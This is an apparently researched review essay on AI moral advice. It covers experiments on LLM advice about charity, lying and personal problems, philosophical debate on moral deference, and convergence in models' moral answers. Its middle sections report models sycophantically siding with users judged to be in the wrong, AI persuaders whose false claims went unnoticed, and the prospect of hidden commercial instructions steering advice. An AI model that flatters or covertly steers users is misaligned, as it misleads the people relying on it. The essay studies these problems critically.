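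Effort doesn't explain the result. The LLM wrote 525 words per conversation, against 65 for the human advisers, and it more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. But when advisers named a sum, they suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 for the LLM and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. Maier and colleagues think the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the LLM came to resemble them by accommodating their views.

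That may have made a difference to the charity. In the laptop study by Landes and colleagues, people moved about a ninth of the way toward the adviser's position. If the LLM had urged everyone to give the full £97 and people had moved by the same proportion, the average donation would have risen by about £7. This is only an illustration, since many people would dismiss advice to give everything away. But it shows why a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor predictor of the advice it will give in conversation.

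Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study of economic games by Babin and Chauhan, in which human advice led to more generous behavior than AI advice did. Maier and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used one-way advice, which gives an AI no chance to adapt to the person.

### Advice to lie

Advice had a clear effect on behavior when it encouraged people to lie for money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point was worth 50p, although the researchers paid only one participant in ten. They couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in a group lied.

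Most of the 1,817 participants first read a short piece of advice for or against honesty. Some of the advice came from people, who could earn a bonus if a reader followed it. The rest came from GPT-J, an early open language model that the researchers had trained on the human-written advice.

Participants who read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so they were already lying a little. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.60 when an AI wrote it and 4.59 when a human did. Advice to be honest left the average at about 4, whether an AI or a human wrote it. If everyone were honest, 17% would report a six, but 21% did without advice and 32% did after AI advice to lie.

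These participants didn't know who had written the advice, and they guessed correctly exactly half the time. Other participants who knew the source lied just as much.

Advice to be honest could have reduced lying, since people were lying before they read it. But following it meant giving up money for a reason they already knew, while advice to lie gave them permission to do something profitable. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read advice to lie also rated lying as more common and more acceptable than those who had read advice to be honest did. The advice may have changed their idea of what was normal, but they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so they may have been justifying themselves.

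The extra lying was worth only about 30p per person. GPT-J is also far weaker than any current chatbot, and a current model might refuse to recommend lying or make a better case for honesty.

People may also use an AI to avoid deciding. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) offered participants a choice between two real donations, one to protect a single child from malaria and one to give vitamin supplements to seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, they delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to one, especially if the donation was real.

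This was delegation, which goes further than taking advice. It also seems to conflict with Park and colleagues, who found that people were reluctant to let an AI act for them. But Park's participants were imagining future tasks, while the participants here faced a difficult decision and had an easy way to avoid making it.

### Advice about people's own problems

People might be readier to act on advice about a problem they want to solve. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o were more likely to say they had followed its advice than people who chatted with it about hobbies. Because participants reported this themselves, some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

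Participants were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. An AI grader rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people misjudge the limits of AI.

It's weak evidence of that, though, because the advice may have been worth following. The researchers used an automatic filter to block harmful replies, and when they later checked the flagged ones, they found that only 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. A better test of calibration would include some bad advice and measure whether people followed it less.

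The advice didn't help participants much either. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. Two to three weeks later there was no difference. People who followed the advice did report greater well-being than people who didn't, but so did those who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to improve their lives.

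Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether talking to a friend would have helped more, or whether talking to nobody would have helped just as much.

Giving GPT-4o personal information about participants slightly raised the share who said they followed its advice, from 74% to 78%. Sycophancy overall didn't predict who would follow the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow it when the model had flattered them, but people who invite flattery may differ from others in many ways.

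### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Flattery could do more harm after a quarrel, when the person asking may owe someone an apology. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

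The models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended for two years to be unemployed while dating a girlfriend. The model replied that the pretence seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. A reader could easily take that for neutral analysis, and participants in the experiments that followed found sycophantic and critical AIs equally objective.

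These three experiments involved 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, they chatted live with an AI about a real quarrel of their own. The table compares participants who got the sycophantic AI with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
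|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the 10% drop was half a point on a seven-point scale. People know much more about their own quarrels than about someone else's, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less when the quarrel is their own.

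Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Writing a letter is closer to behavior than giving a rating, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone made peace with the person they had quarreled with in real life.

We also can't tell which kind of AI had the effect, because there was no neutral version for comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic AI may have discouraged people from apologizing, or the critical one may have encouraged them to. The second possibility would be encouraging, since it would mean that an AI that disagrees with people can help them make up. Either way, a developer's choice between the two would matter.

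Participants rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They may not have noticed that its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

### Was Reddit a fair comparison?

The claim that AI is more sycophantic than people depends on which people it is compared with. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to a 2025 preprint of their paper. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also raised questions about the human baselines in a letter to Science, according to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Another weakness is that the forum comparison used posts whose writers Reddit users had condemned,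 so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had used neutral outsiders as their baseline because people often see AI as one. They added that their findings held when they used the judgments of paid online participants instead of those of Reddit users.

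The lottery experiment is a closer comparison because the human and AI advisers had the same task and similar instructions. The LLM advisers affirmed what the participant was doing nearly twice as often as the human advisers did, as graded by a version of the Cheng study's method. So the difference isn't just due to how people talk on Reddit. But Reddit does seem to exaggerate how much ordinary people push back, since only 3% of the human advisers openly challenged the participant's plan, compared with none of the LLM advisers.

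The grading counted implicit affirmation, such as helping with a plan without questioning it. It's also hard to object when someone wants to keep part of a lottery prize. Human advisers might have disagreed more with someone who had lied to a partner for two years.

### AI with instructions to persuade

The LLM in the lottery experiment was told to advise on the donation and stay on topic, and had no position to defend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed AI systems to argue for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it in a text chat. The researchers didn't tell them whether the other party was a person or an AI.

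The AI raised agreement about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3. The debaters had helped choose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced for two sessions against the AI that beat them. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and it mattered little whether the claims were true. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, as their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims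 in the conversation.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Others chatted with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised donations by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The canvassers might have done better face to face.

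Most of the effect on opinions had faded 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the fundraising experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. But fading matters less for actions than for opinions, because it doesn't reverse the first donation or undo a promise that someone broke on an AI's advice.

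### Goals, pressure and cost

| Study | What the AI did | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Advised without a set goal | Donation from a possible £97 prize | None detected |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advised on a personal problem | Reports of following its advice | 16 points above a chat about hobbies |
| Leib and colleagues | Encouraged lying | Reported die rolls | 0.6 points higher |
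| Leib and colleagues | Encouraged honesty | Reported die rolls | None detected |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsed the user instead of criticizing | Willingness to make amends | 10–28% lower |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy | Opinion | About 13 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy | Opinion 5 to 10 months later | About 2 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a policy at a debater's length and speed | Opinion | About 10 points |
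| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked for donations | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21p higher |

The two donation experiments make the most useful comparison. In both, people chatted live by text with recent models about giving money to charities that help children survive, but only the AI instructed to raise money had a detectable effect. The instructions are the obvious explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Giving away some of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away a large share of £97, and the lottery participants had named a sum before the chat, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

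*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that instructions matter. It compared models instructed to argue for a political side with models given no such instructions. The instructions sharply increased the models' persuasive effect. Models without them had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth finding.

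How hard the AI pushes matters too. The AI that had to keep to the debaters' length and speed changed opinions by about 4 points less than the unrestricted one with the same goal. Chatbots in ordinary use often accommodate the user instead of pushing. This won't move all users in one direction, so the effect may not show up in an average. For example, if one person is inclined to apologize after a quarrel and another isn't, a chatbot that agrees with both leaves each surer than before. This is most likely to harm people who needed someone to disagree with them.

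Cost also matters, because changing an opinion costs nothing. The die-roll advice changed behavior only when following it earned people money. Yet cost can't be the whole explanation, since the fundraising AI got people to give money away. Researchers also can't assume that whatever changes opinions will change behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which shares some researchers with the debating experiments, found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues say of that work that effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

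### Who decides what the adviser wants?

If an AI's influence depends on its instructions, then so does the risk of relying on it. The developer trains the model, and a company that builds a service on it can add instructions that users never see. Someone asking for moral advice therefore has to trust the developer and any such company.

Developers can produce a bad adviser without meaning to, because a model trained to please its users may take their side in every quarrel. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct this, since users prefer sycophantic models. They suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

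Hackenburg and colleagues warn that deliberate persuasion could give more influence to governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone had access, developers could still decide which positions their models would argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones, and an AI that argued with accurate facts could leave people better informed. Since people are bad at noticing false claims, they would depend on the developer to keep the facts accurate.

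Users can't rely on their sense of being manipulated either, because an adviser that agrees with them seems to put them at ease. In the lottery experiment, participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or an LLM.

Suppose the laptop seller asks the website's assistant whether to break the promise to the uncle. If the website takes a commission, it has a reason to instruct the assistant to favor the online sale. The assistant could do this without lying, by saying a lot about what the extra $100 would buy and very little about the uncle. Telling the seller about the commission might not help much, since the investment chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment was just as persuasive when people knew that the bank behind it had an interest in their choice.

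## When is it a mistake to defer about right and wrong?

Deferring to an assistant whose owner takes a commission is a mistake because the commission may bias its advice. Many philosophers think it would be wrong in some way to defer even to an honest assistant that was nearly always right. Others think believing a reliable adviser about morality is as sensible as believing a doctor about medicine, and sometimes a duty. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because almost nobody in the debate thinks moral deference is always wrong.

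### The physicist and the vegetarian

Imagine a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat. His wife tells him it's immoral, and he believes her and gives it up. When friends ask why he is a vegetarian, he says his wife told him meat was wrong. The example comes from *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast in which they interview the Princeton philosopher of that name. Most people find the man's answer odd, but they wouldn't find it odd if he turned left at a junction because his wife has the better sense of direction, or if he believed a physicist who told him there is really no "up".

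If the wife knows more about farms or about how much animals suffer, he would be deferring to her about facts, which is fine. McGrath is interested in what she calls pure moral deference, where both people know the same facts and one adopts the other's moral view because her judgment seems better.

*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) describes someone who asks a priest whether to lie when their parents ask if they were good parents. The person already believes in honesty and in honoring parents, and wants help only with weighing the two. Howell finds this deference somewhat troubling, and more so if the person can't tell which values the priest used. He is most troubled when someone adopts a new value just because the priest holds it.

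There are exceptions. Young children have to defer to become moral agents, and Howell thinks sociopaths often should defer too. McGrath adds people who are exhausted or have a stake in a quarrel.

The main explanations of the oddity assume that moral questions have right answers and that some people are better at finding them. A simple alternative would be that there are no right answers, so that believing meat is wrong on your wife's word would be like enjoying a dish because she does. But McGrath points out that most people don't treat morality like taste. They argue about it and campaign for laws, as if there were something to get right, and they still find the vegetarian odd.

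### Knowing what is right without knowing why

The philosopher Alison Hills offered one of the best-known explanations in 2009. As she summarizes it in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a person who defers may know that an act is wrong but doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why means being able to follow an explanation of why the act is wrong and give one in your own words. It also means being able to work out the verdict from the reasons, or the reasons from the verdict, and to do the same in similar cases.

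Suppose a chatbot tells the laptop seller to keep the promise to the uncle, and the seller does. A month later the seller promises a bicycle to a stranger, who never turns up to collect it. Understanding why the first promise mattered would help the seller decide whether this one still binds, but a seller who had only taken the chatbot's word would have to ask again.

Hills also thinks that people who defer deserve less moral credit. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and thought only the first shopkeeper's action had moral worth. Hills considers a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. The act is right and the motive may be good, but the shopkeeper isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. By contrast, Hills's 2009 paper describes a virtuous person as "her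 own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up.

Howell objects to the point about credit with an example of two children who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally's reason for acting is about lying, even though she also got her belief from the priest. This is a good reply, though Hills could say that Sally still doesn't know what makes lying wrong.

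Philosophers also dispute whether moral understanding is as special as Hills claims. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that it is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony if speaker and listener work together. That would help a chatbot's defenders, since a user can keep asking the chatbot to explain its advice.

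Even on Hills's view, deferring is usually less than ideal rather than forbidden. In her analogy, a temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who would go on to finish the bottle shouldn't try to copy them. Similarly, some people should practice making moral judgments, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

### Google Morals

Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. He thinks something would be wrong with a person who simply believed its answers, even if we knew the app was reliable. If he is right, the danger of bad advice can't fully explain what is wrong with deference.

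He supports this with a case of amnesia. If you forgot your wife's name and found out that you used to believe it was Lanie, you should probably believe it again. But if you forgot your moral views and found out that you used to think abortion was wrong, it would seem strange to believe it again for that reason. This is so even though your past self wasn't trying to manipulate you, and you may have no reason to think it was a worse judge than you are now.

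Howell doesn't think a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with moral deference either. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory and can explain any conclusion but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. Ursula has no theory and explains herself poorly, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel has more of what Hills calls understanding, but Ursula has something admirable that he lacks.

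Howell argues that Urkel lacks a unified character. A generous person gives, wants to give, feels good about it and believes it is right, and each of these strengthens the others. A belief taken from the app doesn't bring the actions, desires and feelings with it. You might accept a knowledgeable friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. A psychopath could likewise learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain indifferent to it. The new belief may also conflict with the person's other beliefs in ways they don't notice, because they don't know what supports it.

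This is a criticism of the person, not of the decision to defer. Howell says that if you can't find the answer by yourself without great sacrifice, it may well be that you should almost always defer, since otherwise you might do something wrong.

Hills replies that moral intuitions can have the same faults. You might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much, or have an intuition about stem cell research that is unconnected to anything else you believe. And a true belief from someone reliable could be a first step toward the unified character that Howell wants. McGrath similarly argues that people often come to believe something is wrong before they start to care about it. If that's right, the mistake is less in deferring than in never thinking about the question again.

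### How would you recognize a moral expert?

McGrath argues that we can't check moral advice the way we check a weather forecast. You don't need to be a meteorologist to find out which weather app is best, because you can go outside and see whether it's raining. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, would disagree about many moral cases. You would have to use your own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable, and if you trusted that judgment, you might not need an expert.

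According to Pierson and Gibert's interview, people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes. By contrast, someone with a terrible sense of direction can still tell whose directions got them home.

Qualifications don't settle whose moral judgment to defer to. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason logically, grasp moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to think. McGrath objects that any student who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet all five criteria and still disagree, so some of them must be wrong. A modern chatbot would do well on most of Singer's list, and McGrath's objection applies to it too. Cholbi goes further and argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, which makes it hard to see how a check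 on expertise could be neutral.

McGrath suggests using a track record. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and after more thought or experience you usually came around to the friend's view. Then it may be reasonable to think the friend is probably right where you still disagree.

This would be harder with a chatbot. AI can be very persuasive, as the experiments with debaters showed, so you might have come to agree with it because it argued well rather than because it was right. The record would be better evidence if you changed your mind later, after seeing how things turned out or talking to other people. It would also become less useful whenever the developer replaced the model.

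We could also check an adviser by seeing whether people's lives go better after they follow the advice. McGrath allows for some such feedback, since acting immorally may make things go worse for people. But a seller who broke the promise might be quite happy with the extra $100, so we would need to ask the uncle instead.

Hills thinks it is easy to exaggerate how hard it is to find someone to trust on a moral question. You don't need someone who is right about everything, only someone with the experience and judgment to be right about this question. Hills also argues that if widespread disagreement is a reason to doubt other people's moral judgments, it is equally a reason to doubt your own. Howell adds that most of us reasonably believe leading physicists, though very few people can check their work. McGrath herself thinks the difficulty is one of degree and would shrink if moral theorists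 came to agree.

Her examples also suggest why the vegetarian seems odd. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to ask the other what the weather is like and simply believe the answer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles cases like this one, in which you defer to someone no better placed than you are.

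### The case for taking someone's word

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks strange examples have misled philosophers. In one of her more ordinary examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's family has offered a sum that will cover less than half the cost. The couple can't decide whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family to contribute more, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Few people would see anything wrong with that.

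Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend may be a better judge. The couple will have to pay for whatever their parents don't, so they have an interest in thinking it's fair to ask. The friend may also be better at recognizing unfairness, which takes practice, like reading X-rays. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice.

Hills could accept this as long as the couple use the friend's view to guide their own thinking rather than simply believe it. But Sliwa points out that if self-interest biased their judgment before they asked, it may also bias how they weigh the answer. Further thought could lead them to talk themselves out of good advice. The laptop seller, who would like an extra $100, has the same problem.

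When deferring about right and wrong does seem mistaken, Sliwa blames faults that are not specific to morality. In one example, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. It's alarming that he needs to ask, but since he does, he is right to phone. Asking a friend about eating meat is unwise because thoughtful people disagree, and another equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. It would be just as unwise to trust one expert on whether a disputed painting is by Monet. Some people also ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser if things go wrong.

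These explanations cover most of the puzzling examples, including Urkel's, since anyone who has to ask whether unnecessary pain is bad already has a problem. Hills agrees that they explain part of the puzzle but says it's disputed whether they explain all of it.

Enoch (2014) argues in *A defense of moral deference* that if an expert is more likely than you to be right, deferring is sometimes admirable and even required. The argument, as summarized in *Moral Deference*, a version of the same paper, is that we ought to minimize our risk of doing wrong when everything else is equal.

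Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the seller judges dilemmas about promises correctly 70% of the time and an adviser does so 85% of the time. Over 100 such dilemmas, the seller would make 30 mistakes alone and 15 by deferring. But the seller has to choose between the two judgments only when they conflict. If there are just two options and the two make their mistakes independently, then with $s$ for the seller's reliability and $a$ for the adviser's, the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

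$$\frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s)+s(1-a)} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.30}{0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.15} \approx 0.71$$

A seller who overrules the adviser is therefore choosing the answer that is probably wrong.

If each mistake costs somebody else $100, refusing to defer costs other people an average of $15 per decision, because it adds 15 percentage points to the risk of a mistake. In return, the seller gets practice at moral thinking and the autonomy of acting on their own judgment. Those benefits might be worth $15, but someone like the uncle pays for them. If each mistake killed someone, refusing to defer would cause an average of 15 more deaths per 100 decisions, and the seller's autonomy would be a very poor reason to refuse.

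Enoch accepts that deference still seems fishy and explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgment. We want people to care about the particular thing that is good or bad, such as the uncle's disappointment, and not just about avoiding whatever happens to be wrong. This is close to Howell's view, except that Enoch doesn't think this concern removes the duty to defer.

The argument is strong when you know that the adviser is more reliable. But suppose the seller thinks there is an even chance that the adviser's reliability is 85% or 55%. The average is 70%, the same as the seller's own reliability, so deferring no longer reduces the expected number of mistakes. In practice, then, Enoch's duty depends on how well people can solve McGrath's problem of recognizing an expert.

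### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral adviser would avoid some of these objections because it would apply the user's own moral criteria to the facts, like the priest who helps someone weigh values they already hold. It would also offer what Sliwa's couple wanted from their friend, since it would have no stake in the outcome and might apply the criteria better than the user.

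*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the objection that such an adviser assumes fixed moral principles, while people's values change with experience and culture. A different problem with today's chatbots is that they usually answer a moral question without first asking what the user values, so the user can't easily tell whose values shaped the answer. Someone who thinks they are getting help weighing their own values may be adopting new ones, which is the kind of deference that troubles Howell most.

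Landes and colleagues think deferring to an LLM is particularly inappropriate. They draw on a 2024 paper by Hicks and co-authors that describes LLMs as bullshitters. Philosophers use the word for speakers who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who try to hide the truth. On this view, an LLM's advice comes from statistical patterns in language and not from any concern for truth or other values.

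But an adviser can be indifferent to the truth and still be reliable, as a thermometer is. If an expert is someone who is more likely to be right than you are, as McGrath suggests, then an indifferent adviser could be one. Indifference matters if it makes an adviser's mistakes harder to anticipate. A friend who cares about getting it right may admit to being unsure, whereas most of the models asked to choose between kidney patients hardly ever took the option of flipping a coin. That is a reason to test a model's reliability more carefully, but enough testing might still justify deference.

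The objection also applies only to deference. Landes and colleagues point out that a good reason is still good when it comes from someone careless or dishonest. But a chatbot can leave out the best reason on the other side or get its facts wrong, and the experiments with bare recommendations suggest that many people don't respond mainly to the reasons.

### Could people lose the ability to judge?

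The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 of moral deskilling, in which people get worse at moral judgment because technology leaves them with less practice. Howell compares virtues with skills, which suggests how this could happen. A doctor who constantly submits lists of symptoms to a computer gets practice at looking things up rather than at diagnosis. Similarly, a person who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may get good at describing quarrels but worse at noticing when they have hurt someone.

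Relying on advice could also improve a person's own moral judgment. Sliwa describes Anna, who can't always tell whether her emails are rude and relies on a friend who can. By checking with the friend, Anna might learn to tell for herself, just as trainees learn to read X-rays by asking a supervisor about the hard ones. A chatbot could teach in the same way, especially if users decide what they think before they ask. Some philosophers would design advisers to ask questions instead of answering them.

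The evidence in the studies of AI advice is indirect. Many people in Rainie and Anderson's survey felt too dependent on LLMs, but that feeling was about thinking in general and doesn't measure moral skill. Landes and colleagues tested whether advice changed a judgment, which doesn't show whether people judged the next dilemma worse. A direct test would assign some people to use a moral adviser for several months and others to do without one, then give both groups unfamiliar dilemmas to judge alone. The researchers would need to measure whether people noticed what mattered and judged similar cases alike, since they couldn't simply mark the verdicts right or wrong.

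### Four questions to ask before deferring

Together, the arguments suggest a practical test for someone who is thinking of taking an adviser's word on a moral question.

| Question | Deferring is easier to justify if | What philosophers dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the adviser more reliable than you on this kind of question? | You are biased, tired or inexperienced, and the adviser has done well on similar questions | Whether you need evidence that the adviser is reliable, or only no reason for doubt |
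| Can you check? | You have often come around to the adviser's view, without its help | Whether any check is independent of your own moral views |
| Would the adviser say the same if you wanted a different answer? | It doesn't know what you want, or has disagreed with you before | Very little, since both sides treat bias as a reason for doubt |
| Does it matter that you understand why? | Other people need you to do the right thing, whatever your reasons | Whether understanding is worth a greater risk of doing wrong |

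An adviser's average reliability can be misleading if how reliable it is depends on what the user wants. If Reddit readers were right about the writers they condemned, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested corrected only about half of the people who most needed correcting. A model that did this badly with them could still have a good average, because it would be right whenever it agreed with a user who was in the right.

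How much it matters that you understand why an act is right depends on the act. If a chatbot tells you to return a lost wallet and you do, the owner gets it back whether or not you understand why you should return it. But if you apologize only because a chatbot advised it, and can't say what you did wrong, the other person may reasonably feel that you haven't apologized at all. You could still take the chatbot's word that you owe an apology, but you would have to work out what it was for before making it.

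For the laptop seller, wrongly breaking the promise would be worse than wrongly keeping it. If the chatbot wrongly recommends keeping it, the seller loses $100 they could have had with a clear conscience. If it wrongly recommends breaking it, the uncle loses a bargain he was counting on, and the seller has wronged him. The seller was also hoping to be told to break the promise. So the seller could reasonably keep it on the chatbot's word alone, but should want much better grounds for breaking it.

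## Could shared AI advisers make moral views more alike?

Shared AI advisers could make moral views more alike, but nobody seems to have shown yet that a population's views have narrowed because people take advice from AI. This narrowing, called moral homogenization, can affect people's verdicts or the reasons they give for them. There is good evidence that different chatbots give similar moral answers. The evidence that their users' moral views become more alike is mixed, and there is little evidence that the effect builds up over time.

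The worry has four steps:

1. A few models advise a great many people.
2. Training pulls those models' answers into a narrow range.
3. People adopt the answers.
4. Later models learn from text that those people write, which narrows the answers further.

A handful of models advise a great many people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at over a billion. Books, newspapers and search engines have also given many people the same information, but *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that chatbots can have more influence on beliefs because they converse like a person and tailor what they say to each user. That tailoring could also limit how alike moral views become, since two users may get different answers.

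### How similar are the models' answers?

The best-known evidence comes from a study of open-ended requests, not of morality. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 replies to each from every model. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Even replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river.

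Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two replies to the same request will usually look similar because they share a subject and a format. When they compared replies that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than the raw scores suggest. In a new test of 15 more recent models, 80.5% of the replies about time mentioned a river, but people might often think of a river too, and neither team collected human replies for comparison.

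Other studies have compared models' moral answers with people's. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 advice requests from Reddit and had two LLMs write possible actions, each expressing a value such as security or achievement. Five American models, five Chinese models and 47 Americans chose between the actions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the labels that models and people gave to ethical questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* counted the values that models and Reddit users mentioned when explaining their verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas.

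| Study | Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Correlation between how often any two of them chose each value | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Agreement on moral labels | 91% | 88% |
| *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | Share of all values mentioned that came from the ten most common | 82% | 35% |

The first comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000 several times, so chance affected the people's results more. Two models could also match in how often they choose each value and still disagree about particular dilemmas. On moral labels, the models agreed only slightly more than people did.

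Models and people differ much more in the reasons they give. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people. But an AI classifier identified the values, and it may have found them more easily in a chatbot's prose than in a Reddit comment.

Models can also agree on questions that divide people. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models and a group of people compared moral profiles that combined several acts. On the comparisons that split people most, all ten models preferred the same profile every time, while individual people chose that profile 62% of the time. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found that five leading models agreed on most verdicts, but that their agreement was close to chance on 21 scenarios. The researchers had chosen those scenarios because the models disagreed about them,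 so the result doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

When models agree, their shared answer may suit some people much better than others. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which replies they preferred to everyday requests. In their hypothetical example, a user tells a chatbot about a loss. One reply offers comfort from the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models replied in English, nearly all leaned toward secular values over traditional ones, and toward self-expression over security. The models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

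*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral scenarios and similarly found that, compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Results varied between developers, but each developer's larger models were further from the American sample than its smaller ones.

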